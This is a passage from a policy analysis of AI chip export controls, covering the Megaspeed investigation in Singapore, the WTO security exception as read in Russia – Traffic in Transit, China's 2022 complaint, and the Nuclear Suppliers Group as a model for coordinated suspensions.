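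The Megaspeed investigation shows the limits of this approach. On the day BIS inspected the company in June 2025, Singaporean police impounded the passport of its then chief executive, Alice Huang, which BIS could not do. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue, but none of the six has been in Singapore since February 2025.

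Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs also says that it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on the day of the inspection. By then, both governments had been investigating the company for at least four months.

Singapore and the United States needed each other's evidence, but Singapore was still missing Supermicro records it had requested from American officials. On 24 November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he was working on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement", according to the journalist Wong (2026) in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. The mechanism would help most if it also let Singapore obtain American company records quickly.

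### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty from 1947, still governs trade in goods between WTO members. Article XI generally forbids members to ban or restrict exports, including through licences. Article I requires them to treat other members equally. Suspending chip exports to China while continuing to supply Japan would normally breach both articles.

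Article XXI lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action falls into one of three categories. It must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms and other goods that directly or indirectly supplies "a military establishment", or be taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations".

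For decades, governments disagreed about whether a country could decide for itself that its restrictions qualified for trade law's security exception. A WTO panel first ruled on the question in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking road and rail shipments of Ukrainian goods through Russian territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure.

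The panel disagreed, but Russia still won. The panel asked three questions:

1. **Was there an emergency?** The panel decided this for itself. It required something like armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes were not enough.
2. **Had Russia identified an essential security interest in good faith?** A government largely chooses its own interests, but it cannot relabel a trade interest as security. The further the emergency is from war, the more precisely it must explain the interest.
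3. **Could the restriction plausibly protect that interest?** This is a low bar. If the link is plausible, the government decides whether the measure is necessary.

The first question was easy because relations between Russia and Ukraine had deteriorated into armed conflict from 2014. It was much harder for the United States in a 2022 case about labels on goods from Hong Kong. The panel in that case thought an emergency required a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between countries, and found that the tensions over Hong Kong had not gone that far.

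### China's complaint and two kinds of suspension

China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, two months after BIS introduced them. It alleged that they broke several trade rules, including the ban on export restrictions, and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. The United States replied that WTO dispute settlement was not the place to judge security matters. No panel has ruled on the complaint.

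The three questions from the Russian case can still be applied to the two main grounds for a suspension. The answers in the table are inferences because no panel has considered AI chips.

| Question | Suspension after proven diversion | Suspension based on risk alone |
|---|---|---|
| Does one of the three categories apply? | Probably, if the chips supplied a military user; otherwise the government must show an emergency | Doubtful, unless there is good evidence of a military buyer or an emergency |
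| Is there a genuine security interest? | Probably | Probably, unless the government's conduct suggests a commercial motive |
| Could the suspension plausibly protect it? | Yes | Probably, if the government can explain the risk |

Proof of diversion mainly helps a government answer the third question, which it could probably answer without that proof. The first question depends on relations between states or on who was receiving the goods. Proof that a thousand chips were diverted to a Chinese video company, for example, would show that the American rules had been broken, but not that the trade was supplying a military establishment.

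The Supermicro case could therefore matter more under trade law than Megaspeed's larger number of purchases. If prosecutors prove that some customers had the alleged military ties and that the servers were meant for the Chinese military, the United States could rely on the category for military supplies without showing an emergency. BIS's published reason for listing Megaspeed did not mention the military.

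American policy has also weakened the argument that there is an emergency. BIS approved H200 sales to Chinese companies, which is hard to reconcile with a near-breakdown in relations. A panel might also ask why the government restored H20 sales as part of a bargain over rare-earth magnets if the original suspension protected an essential security interest. The United States could reasonably answer that security policy often involves compromise and that it still refused to sell China its best chips, but it would have to explain its interests in more detail than Russia did.

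A suspension affecting Malaysia would be harder to defend as a response to an emergency, because the United States and Malaysia are not close to conflict. Washington would have to argue that the emergency was in its relations with China and that restricting Malaysia plausibly protected American security. Evidence that smugglers used Malaysia would support the second claim but would not by itself establish the emergency.

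GATT covers goods, so it applies more clearly to chips than to rented computing power or online access to a model such as Fable 5. A separate WTO agreement covers services and has a similar security exception, but countries make different commitments under it. It is also unsettled whether model weights sent over the internet are goods or services.

Even a clear WTO ruling might have little effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, as the United States did in the Hong Kong case. China has more immediate leverage through its own export controls, such as those on rare earths, and has used them in negotiations.

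### The nuclear precedent

Countries that export nuclear technology have an agreed way to respond when a buyer may have broken the rules. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days. Supplier countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China.

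Under the group's guidelines, a supplier that suspects a breach should promptly consult the others to establish whether it happened and how serious it is. During the consultations, each supplier should consider suspending transfers of the most sensitive nuclear items and should not undermine any response the others may adopt. If the suppliers confirm the breach, they should agree on a response, which may include ending nuclear supplies to the recipient country.

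Under the guidelines, suppliers should also consider suspending sensitive transfers to a country if the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear materials and sites, reports that the country is in serious breach of its safeguards agreement. This suspension would apply while the agency investigates.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government makes the final decision. Politics has also weakened them. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual requirement for inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, largely because the United States wanted to sell India civilian nuclear technology. Still, unlike in the Megaspeed case, the guidelines expect governments to share their suspicions early and provide for a temporary halt while they find out what happened.

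No comparable agreement covers AI chips, partly because the United States has had less need for one. The leading designers are American, and the EAR apply to many chips made in Taiwan with American technology, so the United States can stop most of the supply by itself. Nuclear suppliers needed an agreement because a buyer refused by one country could turn to another.

China is both the main rival supplier of AI chips and the main target of the controls. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on nuclear exports because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. China has no similar reason to help keep advanced chips from its own companies. An agreement could include the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which together control most of the advanced supply chain, but its members would disagree about how much trade with China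 to give up.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing international forum for controls on dual-use goods, is poorly suited to coordinating suspensions. Its 42 members exchange information about some of the exports they refuse, but they have no procedure for suspending supplies together. They also decide by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a decision.

Verification would be difficult too. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, and a test explosion is hard to hide, but no independent agency counts AI chips or checks what their owners use them for. Suppliers would first have to agree on what counted as a serious breach, such as the loss of a set number of chips, and on who would check.

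An agreement could still help in countries that chips pass through. Singapore objects to enforcing unilateral controls, but its export law already covers many goods that groups of supplier countries have agreed to control. If those countries agreed to control AI chips and Singapore adopted the control, its customs officers could stop a shipment for lacking a permit, without first finding evidence that someone had lied to the seller.
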